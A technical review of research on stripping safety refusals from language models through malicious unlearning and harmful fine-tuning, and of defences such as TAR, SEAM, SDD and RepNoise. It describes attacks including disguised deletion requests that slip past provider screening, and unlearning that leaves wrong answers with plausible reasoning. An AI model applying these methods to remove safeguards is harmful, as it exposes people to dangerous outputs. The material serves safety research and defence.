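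In real training, the proportions change. According to the theory in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gradient ascent also takes probability from other unlikely responses and shifts it to the most likely one, and this effect strengthens as the suppressed response becomes less likely. In the example, the second refusal would gain the most if it survived; otherwise, the answer would. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which response was already the next most likely after refusal.

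Compliance is a plausible replacement for refusal because a safety-trained model often retains the information needed to answer. If it has also been trained to answer questions helpfully, an answer may well be its most likely response once unlearning suppresses refusal.

Unlearning one refusal can leave the model giving **another refusal**, which is the squeezing effect applied to safety. Mushtaq and colleagues saw this in a Qwen model. Before unlearning, the model told a user who asked about putting a fork in a wall socket that this was dangerous and should never be done. Afterwards, it returned what looked like a web server's "403 Forbidden" page, and it answered a similar question with a short program whose output was always "False". The model had replaced its usual refusals with code, and its refusal rate stayed high throughout that training run. The same model lost most of these refusals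 under a different training set-up, so the objective does not always fail in this way.

A model is more likely to produce nonsense when unlearning goes too far. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a two-stage "probability seesaw". Suppressing the most likely token first raises the probability of the next most likely one. Continued suppression then lowers that one too, until the probability is spread over random tokens. If the model has only one likely token to begin with, this spreading happens without the first stage. A model that nearly always opens its refusals the same way might therefore be vulnerable, although *ReLearn* did not test refusals.

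Gradient ascent produced the broken replies that Song and colleagues excluded from their harmfulness comparisons. These replies appeared only in response to harmful requests, and the models' general utility was intact, whereas the collapse that Yao and colleagues saw spread to ordinary questions. Song and colleagues suggest that the model malfunctions specifically where it would have used the refusals it has lost. This outcome is a failure for an attacker, but someone trying to *prevent* harmful answers could accept it. Yao and colleagues argue that nonsense is acceptable when the only available examples show what to avoid.

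The retain loss affects the outcome only indirectly, by keeping the responses in the retain set likely, and those are normally responses to other prompts. In their TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, though a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. If that is right, a retain set of helpful replies to ordinary requests, with no harmful answers in it, would make fluent compliance more likely than nonsense after refusals are gone, because the model would still tend to answer what it is asked.

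A retain set can also contain refusals, but including them doesn't always preserve them fully. Mushtaq and colleagues made a Mistral model unlearn refusals about physical safety and found that it refused less on other subjects as well. Its refusal rate fell from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity requests and from 96.5% to 39.5% on questions inviting religious bias. When they added refusals on these other subjects to the retain set, the cybersecurity rate recovered to 69.5%, but the bias rate reached only 56.5%.

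### How this differs from learning to comply

Harmful fine-tuning uses the ordinary training loss on a set H of harmful requests paired with answers that comply:

L = average over H of −log p(y|x)

Here y is a compliant answer. The loss falls as y becomes more likely, so training has a definite target, and the gradient shrinks as the model approaches it.

Harmful fine-tuning reduces refusal even though its objective only trains compliance. If it raises the total probability of complying with a request to 0.95, the probability of refusing can be at most 0.05, because the two cannot add up to more than 1. Unlearning lowers the probability of refusing without specifying what the model should do instead. If that probability falls to 0.05, the remaining 0.95 could be compliance, nonsense or any mixture of the two. In practice, the result depends on the model's existing tendencies.

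Fine-tuning and unlearning therefore need different data. Mushtaq and colleagues had to obtain harmful answers from another, unaligned model for their fine-tuning comparison, but their unlearning runs used only refusals.

Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss are clearly unlearning, since they only lower the probability of the targeted text. DPO is also meant to raise the probability of a preferred response, so whether it counts as unlearning or harmful fine-tuning depends on what that response is. When Song and colleagues used DPO to unlearn refusals, the preferred response was neutral text, so nothing in the data demonstrated compliance. They also tested "harmful DPO", which uses the same formula but which they class as harmful fine-tuning. With a refusal as the dispreferred response and a harmful answer as the preferred one, a single update would penalise refusing and favour complying.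 Even then, Razin and colleagues' results mean that the preferred answer may not gain probability.

Some methods that researchers call unlearning include no loss term that directly makes any response less likely. One trains the model to reply "I don't know" to every prompt in the forget set, using the ordinary training loss. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same loss, with a harmful answer in place of "I don't know". An unlearning method would also include harmful fine-tuning if its retain set contained compliant answers to harmful requests. Readers can therefore tell which kind of attack an experiment tested from which responses the training made more likely and which it made less likely, but not from the method's name.

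## What experiments found, and why refusals are easily lost

Song and colleagues presented the most direct test of using unlearning to remove refusals at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They used two small open-weight models that had already had safety training, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). They applied each of the four unlearning methods separately, using forget sets of about 500 refusals each. They then tested the altered models on two sets of harmful requests, HEx-PHI (300 requests in ten categories) and LLM-LAT (4,948 requests).

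| Model and method | Harmfulness score, HEx-PHI (%) | Harmfulness score, LLM-LAT (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 7.3 | 2.8 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA, DPO | 61.3 | 56.8 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 67.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| LLaMA, task vector | 32.0 | 14.5 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA, gradient ascent | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| Phi, original | 5.0 | 0.4 | 59.4 |
| Phi, DPO | 77.3 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Phi, NPO | 75.7 | 72.7 | 58.5 |
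| Phi, task vector | 25.0 | 5.7 | 57.0 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 35.0 (many broken) | 25.0 (many broken) | 59.1 |

After NPO, LLaMA gave unsafe responses to two-thirds of the HEx-PHI requests and lost only 1.4 points of utility. DPO and NPO were about equally effective. On LLaMA, NPO was more effective on one set of requests and DPO on the other. HEx-PHI has only 300 requests, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. Task-vector subtraction was much less effective, especially on Phi.

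No model lost more than about 4 points on any of the five tests averaged in the utility score, so the average does not mask a large loss on one of them. On the test that requires written answers to trivia questions, the largest loss was 4.1 points, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' altered models typically lost 10 to 30 points on questions of that kind.

LLaMA gave more unsafe responses in all ten categories, but the size of the increase varied. It consistently gave fewer unsafe responses to requests involving hate, harassment or violence than to requests about malware. Song and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered some categories more heavily than others.

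Further experiments used conditions closer to those of a hosted service. When a provider screened deletion requests and the attacker disguised the refusals as legitimate requests, NPO still raised LLaMA's HEx-PHI score to between 56.7% and 60.7%, depending on the disguise. Phi's scores varied more, from 35.7% to 72.3%. With a forget set of only 50 refusals, harmfulness scores rose about fivefold on average. When harmless deletion requests outnumbered the malicious ones by ten to one, the scores rose about sixfold.

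Mushtaq and colleagues obtained similar results when they used NPO to remove refusals about cybersecurity from two other models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral's refusal rate on that subject fell from 67% to 6%, and Qwen's from 93% to 10%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.3 points.

Neither unlearning nor fine-tuning on compliant answers was clearly stronger. Fine-tuning brought the refusal rates down to 7.5% and 13%, slightly higher than after unlearning. Fine-tuning did better on requests about physical safety, where Mistral still refused 37% after unlearning and 26% after fine-tuning, and Qwen refused 18% and 13%. But it lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 6.2 points, compared with 0.2 for unlearning.

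### Broken answers that counted as unsafe

Gradient ascent appeared to raise Phi's HEx-PHI score to 35.0%, but many of the responses counted in that score were useless. Song and colleagues read the responses that their classifier had marked unsafe and found that 48.6% were broken. If the same proportion applies to HEx-PHI, Phi's score would be about 18% without the broken responses.

The error was much larger with one of the disguised forget sets. Phi scored 67.7% after gradient ascent, but 95.1% of the responses marked unsafe were broken. Removing them leaves a score of about 3%, below the 5.0% Phi scored before the attack. Based on the classifier alone, Phi would appear to be one of the most dangerous models in the study, even though it had largely stopped producing coherent text.

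Broken responses appeared mostly under gradient ascent, so the DPO and NPO results are more reliable. Even those results don't show real-world harm, because nobody tested whether the answers would help someone carry out a harmful plan. A model with 3 billion parameters may also provide little that such a person couldn't easily find elsewhere.

### Why GPT-4o changed less

GPT-4o changed much less. Its rate of unsafe responses on HEx-PHI rose from 7.7% to 17.0% with DPO and to 16.7% with an approximation of NPO. Out of 300 requests, the DPO result is an increase from about 23 unsafe responses to about 51.

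The attack passed OpenAI's checks on the training data and the trained model, but the response filter was still running. An unsafe response counted only if the model wrote it and the filter let it through, so these figures describe the whole service and not just the model.

If the altered model complied with half of the requests and the filter stopped two-thirds of those answers, the score would be about 17%. A model that complied with 17% of requests would get the same score without a filter. The published figures are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

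The limited choice of training settings may have weakened the attack too, since the best settings for unlearning differed from model to model. The experiment also can't rule out that GPT-4o is harder to alter, perhaps because it is larger or had more thorough safety training.

The filter and the limited settings would not restrict someone who has the weights, so the LLaMA and Phi results are a better guide to what that person could do, at least with a small model.

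### Losing refusals without harmful training data

In January 2026, Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of models: 13 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and three commercial ones. Their refusal unlearning method fine-tunes models without harmful training data. They reported safety scores, the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe.

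Since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, Guo and colleagues also ran it as a control, on benign examples and with the same settings. Averaging their results over the 13 open-weight models gives these safety scores:

| Test set | Original (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After refusal unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.5 | 74.2 | 43.3 |
| HEx-PHI | 90.8 | 68.4 | 43.4 |
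| Sorry-Bench | 77.3 | 37.5 | 27.6 |

Refusal unlearning lowered safety scores by about 50 points on average. The paper gives the reduction as "over 60%" in one place and about 50% in another, and the individual results support the lower figure.

On AdvBench and HEx-PHI, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for less than half of the drop in safety score. On Sorry-Bench it accounted for about 40 of the 50 points lost, and five of the 13 models scored lower after ordinary fine-tuning than after refusal unlearning. Sorry-Bench covers 44 narrow categories and uses a different classifier, which may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning cannot explain their results, which is well supported on AdvBench and HEx-PHI but much less so on Sorry-Bench.

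The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was an exception to the average. It had few refusals to lose, giving safe responses to only 22.5% of Sorry-Bench requests before the attack, and this share rose to 40.2% afterwards.

Larger models were not clearly more resistant. In the Gemma-2 family, the model with 2 billion parameters lost 59 points on HEx-PHI, the 9-billion model 51 and the 27-billion model 52. Llama-3.3-70B also lost 51. Hosted models were not always protected either. Guo and colleagues altered Gemini-2.5-flash-lite through the provider's fine-tuning service, and its HEx-PHI score fell from 97.0% to 52.1%, a far greater change than Song and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

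Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general abilities, and the amount lost varied. The Gemma-2 models largely kept their ability to turn questions into database queries, while gpt-oss-20b lost much of it. Performance fell more on harder tasks, such as mathematical reasoning. An attacker who wanted a model that was both compliant and capable would have more reason to use the methods Song and colleagues tested.

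### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Malicious unlearning can also target the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before answering. A person can read those steps to check whether the answer makes sense. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, tried to make such models give wrong answers while keeping the reasoning plausible.

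In the main test, two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters classified short texts as positive or negative. The attacker asked to delete 1% to 5% of the training examples. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was wrong and a separate model rated the reasoning as supporting that answer. In one case, the altered model classified a negative text as positive and cited the word "superior" as evidence. At 5%, requests with the attacker's alterations to the text succeeded about three times as often as requests with random alterations.

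The study is small, with only 20 target examples, and it did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues used a safety-training dataset in another experiment, but they measured how closely the model's reasoning and answers matched the expected text, not whether it complied with harmful requests. The main implication for safety is that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a malicious deletion. In some failed attacks, a reader could notice that the answer was wrong while the reasoning still supported the right one, but the successful attacks left no such mismatch.

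### Safety training and the first few words

Refusals may be easy to remove because safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two parts:

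p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 0.5 probability of starting a given answer and a 0.8 probability of finishing it once started, so the probability of the full answer is 0.4. If safety training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0008. The model now almost never gives the answer, but it is still just as likely to finish the answer once it has started.

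Qi and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for this pattern. They first tested a pretrained-only version of Llama-2, which gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When they made each response begin with a refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model learns in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, so safety training can prevent many harmful responses just by making such openings likely.

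They then compared safety-trained models with their pretrained-only versions at each token of harmful answers. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. If safety training raises the chance of a refusal at the first token from 0.10 to 0.98, the divergence there is about 2.2. If there are two possible tokens at a later position and training raises the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.55, the divergence is only about 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

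Llama-2-7B-Chat's behaviour was also consistent with the formula. It normally complied with almost no harmful requests, but it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it was given the first 40.

This helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. The opening of a compliant answer is very unlikely in a safety-trained model, so the ordinary training loss has its strongest effect on those first words. Six updates raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

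The same reasoning does not fully apply to unlearning. The model already gives a refusal's opening tokens a probability close to 1, so gradient ascent makes only a small update to them at first, and NPO starts with the same update. Shallow safety training may therefore explain why an attacker needs to change so little, but it does not explain why unlearning makes the change so quickly. Mushtaq and colleagues measured how far NPO shifted Qwen's probabilities at the first token only, so their measurements cannot show whether the probabilities shifted less at later tokens.

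Qi and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the fine-tuning objective to keep the probabilities of a response's first five tokens close to their original values. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, this protection reduced the rate of harmful responses from 88.9% to 4.6%. It also helped with benign fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% without the protection, but only to 3.2% with it. The first-generation Gemma model barely changed even without the protection, so benign training does not always cause this damage.

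These experiments are good evidence that the opening matters. But the altered objective works as a defence only when a provider controls the training, because someone who holds the weights can train with the ordinary objective instead.

Qi and colleagues also tried deepening the safety training by teaching Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful start. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model then produced harmful text 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the deeper training, though less completely in several cases, so the shallowness of safety training is only part of the problem.

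### A small part of the model's internal state

Refusals may also depend on a small part of what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers. Researchers can remove one direction and keep the others, much as someone could delete the east–west part of a map reference and keep the north–south part. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction governs safety refusals.

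Łucki and colleagues tested how far this holds for Zephyr-7B, which they trained with DPO to refuse questions on hazardous topics in biology and computer security. The training cut its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 27.9% (guessing would score 25%). They scored answers as Dombrowski and colleagues did, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

Removing one direction at each layer raised accuracy back to 50.7%, and disabling 2.4% of the model's weights in a separate test raised it back to 50.4%. Each change undid about 60% of the training's effect, so a small part of the model provided much of the protection, but probably not all. The training covered only two subjects, and broader safety training might spread its effect more widely.

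Refusals do not all seem to depend on a single mechanism. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals about cybersecurity from Mistral and Qwen, refusals on other subjects did not disappear. Mistral's refusal rate on physical safety fell from 94% to 64%, but it still refused 99% of toxic requests and 94.5% of requests inviting religious bias. Qwen's refusal rates on these three subjects fell by no more than 7 percentage points.

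At least two explanations would reconcile these results with Arditi and colleagues' finding. A model may use partly separate mechanisms to refuse requests on different subjects. Or it may recognise each subject separately and then use a shared mechanism to refuse, in which case unlearning may have damaged mainly its recognition of cybersecurity requests. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

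Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which other refusals unlearning would affect. In an early layer of the original Mistral model, activations for cybersecurity requests resembled those for safety requests, while activations for safety requests overlapped with those for every other subject. Consistent with this, removing refusals about cybersecurity mainly affected refusals about safety, while removing refusals about safety affected many subjects. If this holds more widely, developers could identify which refusals are most likely to disappear together, but so far the evidence comes from removing refusals about only two subjects.

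### Knowledge that remains after the model stops answering

Łucki and colleagues also measured how much hazardous knowledge survives in a model that no longer shows it. Besides the DPO model, they tested two models in which unlearning had targeted the hazardous knowledge itself, one with NPO and the other with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues proposed along with the WMDP questions. Łucki's team then fine-tuned each model on ten examples with none of the hazardous material.

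| Protection | Accuracy with protection (%) | Accuracy after ten examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |

The original model scored 64.4%, so this brief training undid most of the protection in all three cases. The knowledge must already have been in the weights, because ten examples without the relevant facts could not have taught a model to answer hundreds of specialist questions. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

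These results support the idea that an attacker who removes refusals gains access to knowledge the model never lost. They also undermine the claim that unlearning knowledge differs fundamentally from training a model to refuse, since the same techniques reversed both.

NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removed some knowledge more deeply. But it also damaged the model's general performance more, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

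NPO tends to suppress what it targets more than erase it, which could also be a problem for attackers who use it to remove refusals. Some trace of the refusals may survive in the weights, and a later developer might be able to restore them with little training. None of these experiments tested this.

### Losing refusals by accident

Training meant to strengthen a model's refusals can weaken them. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more often, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell by more than half, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The researchers were not trying to keep the models helpful, so the drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness.

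Razin and colleagues call the underlying effect likelihood displacement, because probability moves from both responses in a training pair to other responses. They had models write two responses to each unsafe request, and marked refusals as preferred over answers. But the models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of cases both responses were refusals, and one had to be marked as dispreferred. Training made that refusal less likely, much as an attacker would by putting it in a forget set. The preferred refusal was so similar that it became less likely too.

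To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score:

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

S₊ is the sum of the model's internal representations as it processes the preferred response, and S₋ is the same for the dispreferred response. Each is a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. Real lists are very long, but this example uses two numbers. If S₊ is (3, 1) and S₋ is (3, 2), the score is (9 + 2) − (9 + 1) = 1. If S₋ is instead (−1, 3), the score is (−3 + 3) − (9 + 1) = −10. A higher score predicts more displacement, so the first pair is riskier to train on.

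Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two answers tended to score higher than pairs of a refusal and an answer. When Razin and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, training raised refusal rates as intended. Adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred responses also kept refusal rates from falling, but produced less improvement.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues makes the attacks less surprising. If training a model to make some refusals less likely can reduce refusals in general, even when every training pair also contains a preferred response, then doing the same without preferred responses to counteract it should be at least as damaging. Razin and colleagues do not claim that preference training always has this effect, and many developers have used it successfully.

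### Newer models and better safety training

The models in these experiments are now old, and none was released in 2026. Llama-2 dates from 2023, LLaMA-3.2, Phi-3 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the newest models that Guo and colleagues tested, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, from 2025. The largest model of known size in these experiments has about 70 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest that Dombrowski and colleagues studied, so it remains uncertain how unlearning affects refusals in the very largest models.

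Guo and colleagues' results give little sign that refusals became harder to remove between 2023 and 2025. Llama-2-13B lost 51 points on HEx-PHI, and gpt-oss-20b lost 53. The comparison is rough because the models came from different developers and the attacks used different training settings.

Better safety training might still help. Qi and colleagues' deeper training gave some protection against harmful fine-tuning, and Razin and colleagues produced models that refused more often by choosing training pairs more carefully. But neither group tested whether its changes made refusals harder to remove by unlearning, so this is unknown.

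## Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning defences are meant to make refusals hard to remove, which ordinary safety training does little to achieve. Harmful fine-tuning succeeds only if the altered model complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by which of these two outcomes they are designed to prevent. Some are designed to stop the model from learning to comply, while others let it learn but are designed to make the training ruin its other abilities.

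*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a defence against harmful fine-tuning. An attack should take as many training steps as possible, the model should otherwise behave as before, the defence should work against harmful examples its designers did not use, and other people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Resistance to attack is not enough on its own, because a developer could achieve it by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model useless.

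### TAR: practising against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tune the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measure how unsafe it has become, and then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm. They repeat this hundreds of times. The objective is

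L = λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where θ is the original weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and H penalises harm after that attack. R is a retain loss that keeps harmless text likely and the model's internal states close to their original values. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary performance.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because an exact adjustment would require tracing how each original weight affected all 64 steps, which takes too much computation. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and lowering the attacked weight would reduce the penalty. TAR then lowers the original weight, assuming the attack would still add about 0.03.

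Tamirisa and colleagues tried using the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed as H, but the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so the attack still worked. For weapons knowledge they used entropy instead, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens. Training for high entropy after an attack kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulation. To protect refusals, they used the DPO loss, which favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

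TAR worked well on weapons knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered 70.5% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. Tamirisa and colleagues first suppressed this knowledge by other means and then applied TAR, which left accuracy at 28.1%. After 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy averaged 35.2%. With RMU, an unlearning method without this protection, accuracy rose from 31.2% before the attacks to 64.9% after them.

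The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary safety-trained one.

TAR's protection also depends on which attacks its designers simulate during training. A two-stage attack that Tamirisa and colleagues left out of training raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%, but when they included a short version of it, much longer versions reached only 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, developers have to find those weaknesses before release, while attackers can look for others afterwards.

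### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, a defence from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes use of the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change a loss. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers. A harmful fine-tuning step of size η changes the weights by −η g_h. To a first approximation, it changes the ordinary loss by

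−η (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss. Suppose a model has only two weights, the harmful-loss gradient g_h is (1, 2), the ordinary-loss gradient g_b is (−2, −1) and the learning rate η is 0.1. The attacker's fine-tuning step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5, which makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also raises the ordinary loss by about 0.4, which makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

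SEAM trains the model towards this state with the objective

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. In the example it is −0.8. L_refuse is the ordinary training loss on refusals. L_unlearn is a form of gradient ascent on harmful answers, so SEAM uses unlearning as part of the defence. This term is meant to move the model further from compliance, so that an attacker has to take more of the damaging steps.

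Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 harmful examples at five attack strengths. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score, expressed here out of 100. The undefended model ended between 47.3 and 80.4, and the model defended with SEAM never went above 5.5. The SEAM model's average accuracy on four general tests fell from 50.8% to 47.9% after the weakest attack and to 26.6% after the strongest, which left it producing strings of disconnected words.

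The damage was also hard to repair. Wang and colleagues used about 50 times as much computation trying to restore a ruined model as they had used to attack it, and raised its accuracy only from 24.5% to 25.8%. The difficulty of repair matters less because an attacker can go back to a clean copy of the downloaded model.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10 while accuracy stays above 30%. None of the main attacks on Llama-2 met this standard, but two attacks on newer models did. One left Llama-3.1-8B with a harmfulness score of 12.6 and accuracy of 35.5%, and the other left Llama-3.2-3B with a score of 17.5 and accuracy of 40.4%. SEAM failed only narrowly in these cases, since the undefended versions scored about 78 for harmfulness after the same attacks. The results suggest that SEAM works less reliably on some models than on others.

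### SDD: answering a different question

Self-Degraded Defense, or SDD, also aims to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, but its procedure is much simpler. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful request with a well-written answer to an unrelated question, such as instructions for making coffee, and uses a text-similarity model to screen out answers that might happen to be relevant. It then trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary training loss, the same loss that harmful fine-tuning uses with compliant answers.

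An attacker who trains the SDD model to comply with harmful requests has to make its irrelevant answers less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this will damage the model's general performance, because those answers are the kind of text it should produce for ordinary users.

But refusals are also fluent text, and harmful fine-tuning can suppress them without much harm to a model's other abilities. SDD's answers cover far more subjects than refusals do, so suppressing them might do more damage. The accompanying proof doesn't settle this. It shows that general ability falls under certain conditions in a highly simplified model, but not that real language models meet those conditions.

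After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat model gave responses with the worst possible harm rating 80.0% of the time, while the SDD model gave none. Chen and colleagues point out that some of the SDD model's responses could still be harmful despite receiving a lower rating. Training on harmful data also reduced the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, as intended. SDD was less effective on the pretrained-only version of Llama-2-7B, where 18.1% of responses received the worst rating, compared with 43.3% without the defence.

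Because it is odd for a product to answer a dangerous question with a coffee recipe, Chen and colleagues made a variant that first says it is refusing and then gives the irrelevant answer. This variant resisted attacks about as well as the original.

### RepNoise and Booster

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove what harmful fine-tuning would otherwise recover. Rosati and colleagues start from evidence that safety training leaves a model's harmful capabilities largely in place. They use three losses:

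L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign in front of it means the model is trained to increase that loss by gradient ascent. L_noise measures how much the model's activations on harmful text differ from random noise. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to write a harmful answer.

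Gradient ascent changes what the model outputs, but it can leave useful information in earlier layers. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, most of the reduction in harmfulness came from the noise term. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths and used a classifier to score the responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.72 and 0.74. The other two losses alone did no better, scoring between 0.70 and 0.77. RepNoise, which adds the noise term, scored 0.12 or 0.13.

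Rosati and colleagues limit their claim for RepNoise to attacks that use data similar to the data used to build the defence. It worked on categories of harm it had not been trained on, but only when the examples came from the same general source as the training data.

Booster is closer to TAR, but it simulates only one harmful step and penalises how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers. If a step would normally reduce the loss by 0.4 and Booster limits the reduction to 0.1, an attacker needs about four times as many steps for the same progress, provided the effect lasts beyond the first step.

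### Tests by other researchers

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues independently re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. As Zloczower and colleagues recount, small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, data format or training program, were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Tamirisa and colleagues then found two mistakes in their work. The harmless data they had used to preserve TAR's abilities contained some of the hazardous material. A software fault had also caused their test attacks to present data in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected both, TAR held consistently for 500 steps but gave variable results at 1,000.

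Defences other than TAR also did worse in outside tests. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

Such disputes are hard to settle when every team uses different attacks and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues first released *TAMPERBENCH*, an attempt at a common test, in February 2026. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates responses from 0 to 1 according to whether they comply and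 how specific and convincing they are.

Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, and the other four defences did little against deliberate attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and SDD changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. These versions used the original papers' settings, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR for each model. The strongest fine-tuning attack still reached at least 0.82 every time.

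The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR cut it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The original results may therefore have been accurate for the attacks the designers had in mind.

Zloczower and colleagues considered attack length in a May 2026 survey of 15 defences. They argue that all 15 rely on limited assumptions about the attacker, which nothing enforces once a model is released. For example, TAR and Booster simulate a short attack, while SEAM and SDD rely on a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour that the attacker's training can gradually undo.

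To test this, they applied six defences, including Booster and SDD, to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps). They did this at three learning rates, which control the size of each step, for a total of 72 runs.

In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay harmful fine-tuning but do not prevent it. Harmfulness usually rose within the first pass through the data, as it did in undefended models.

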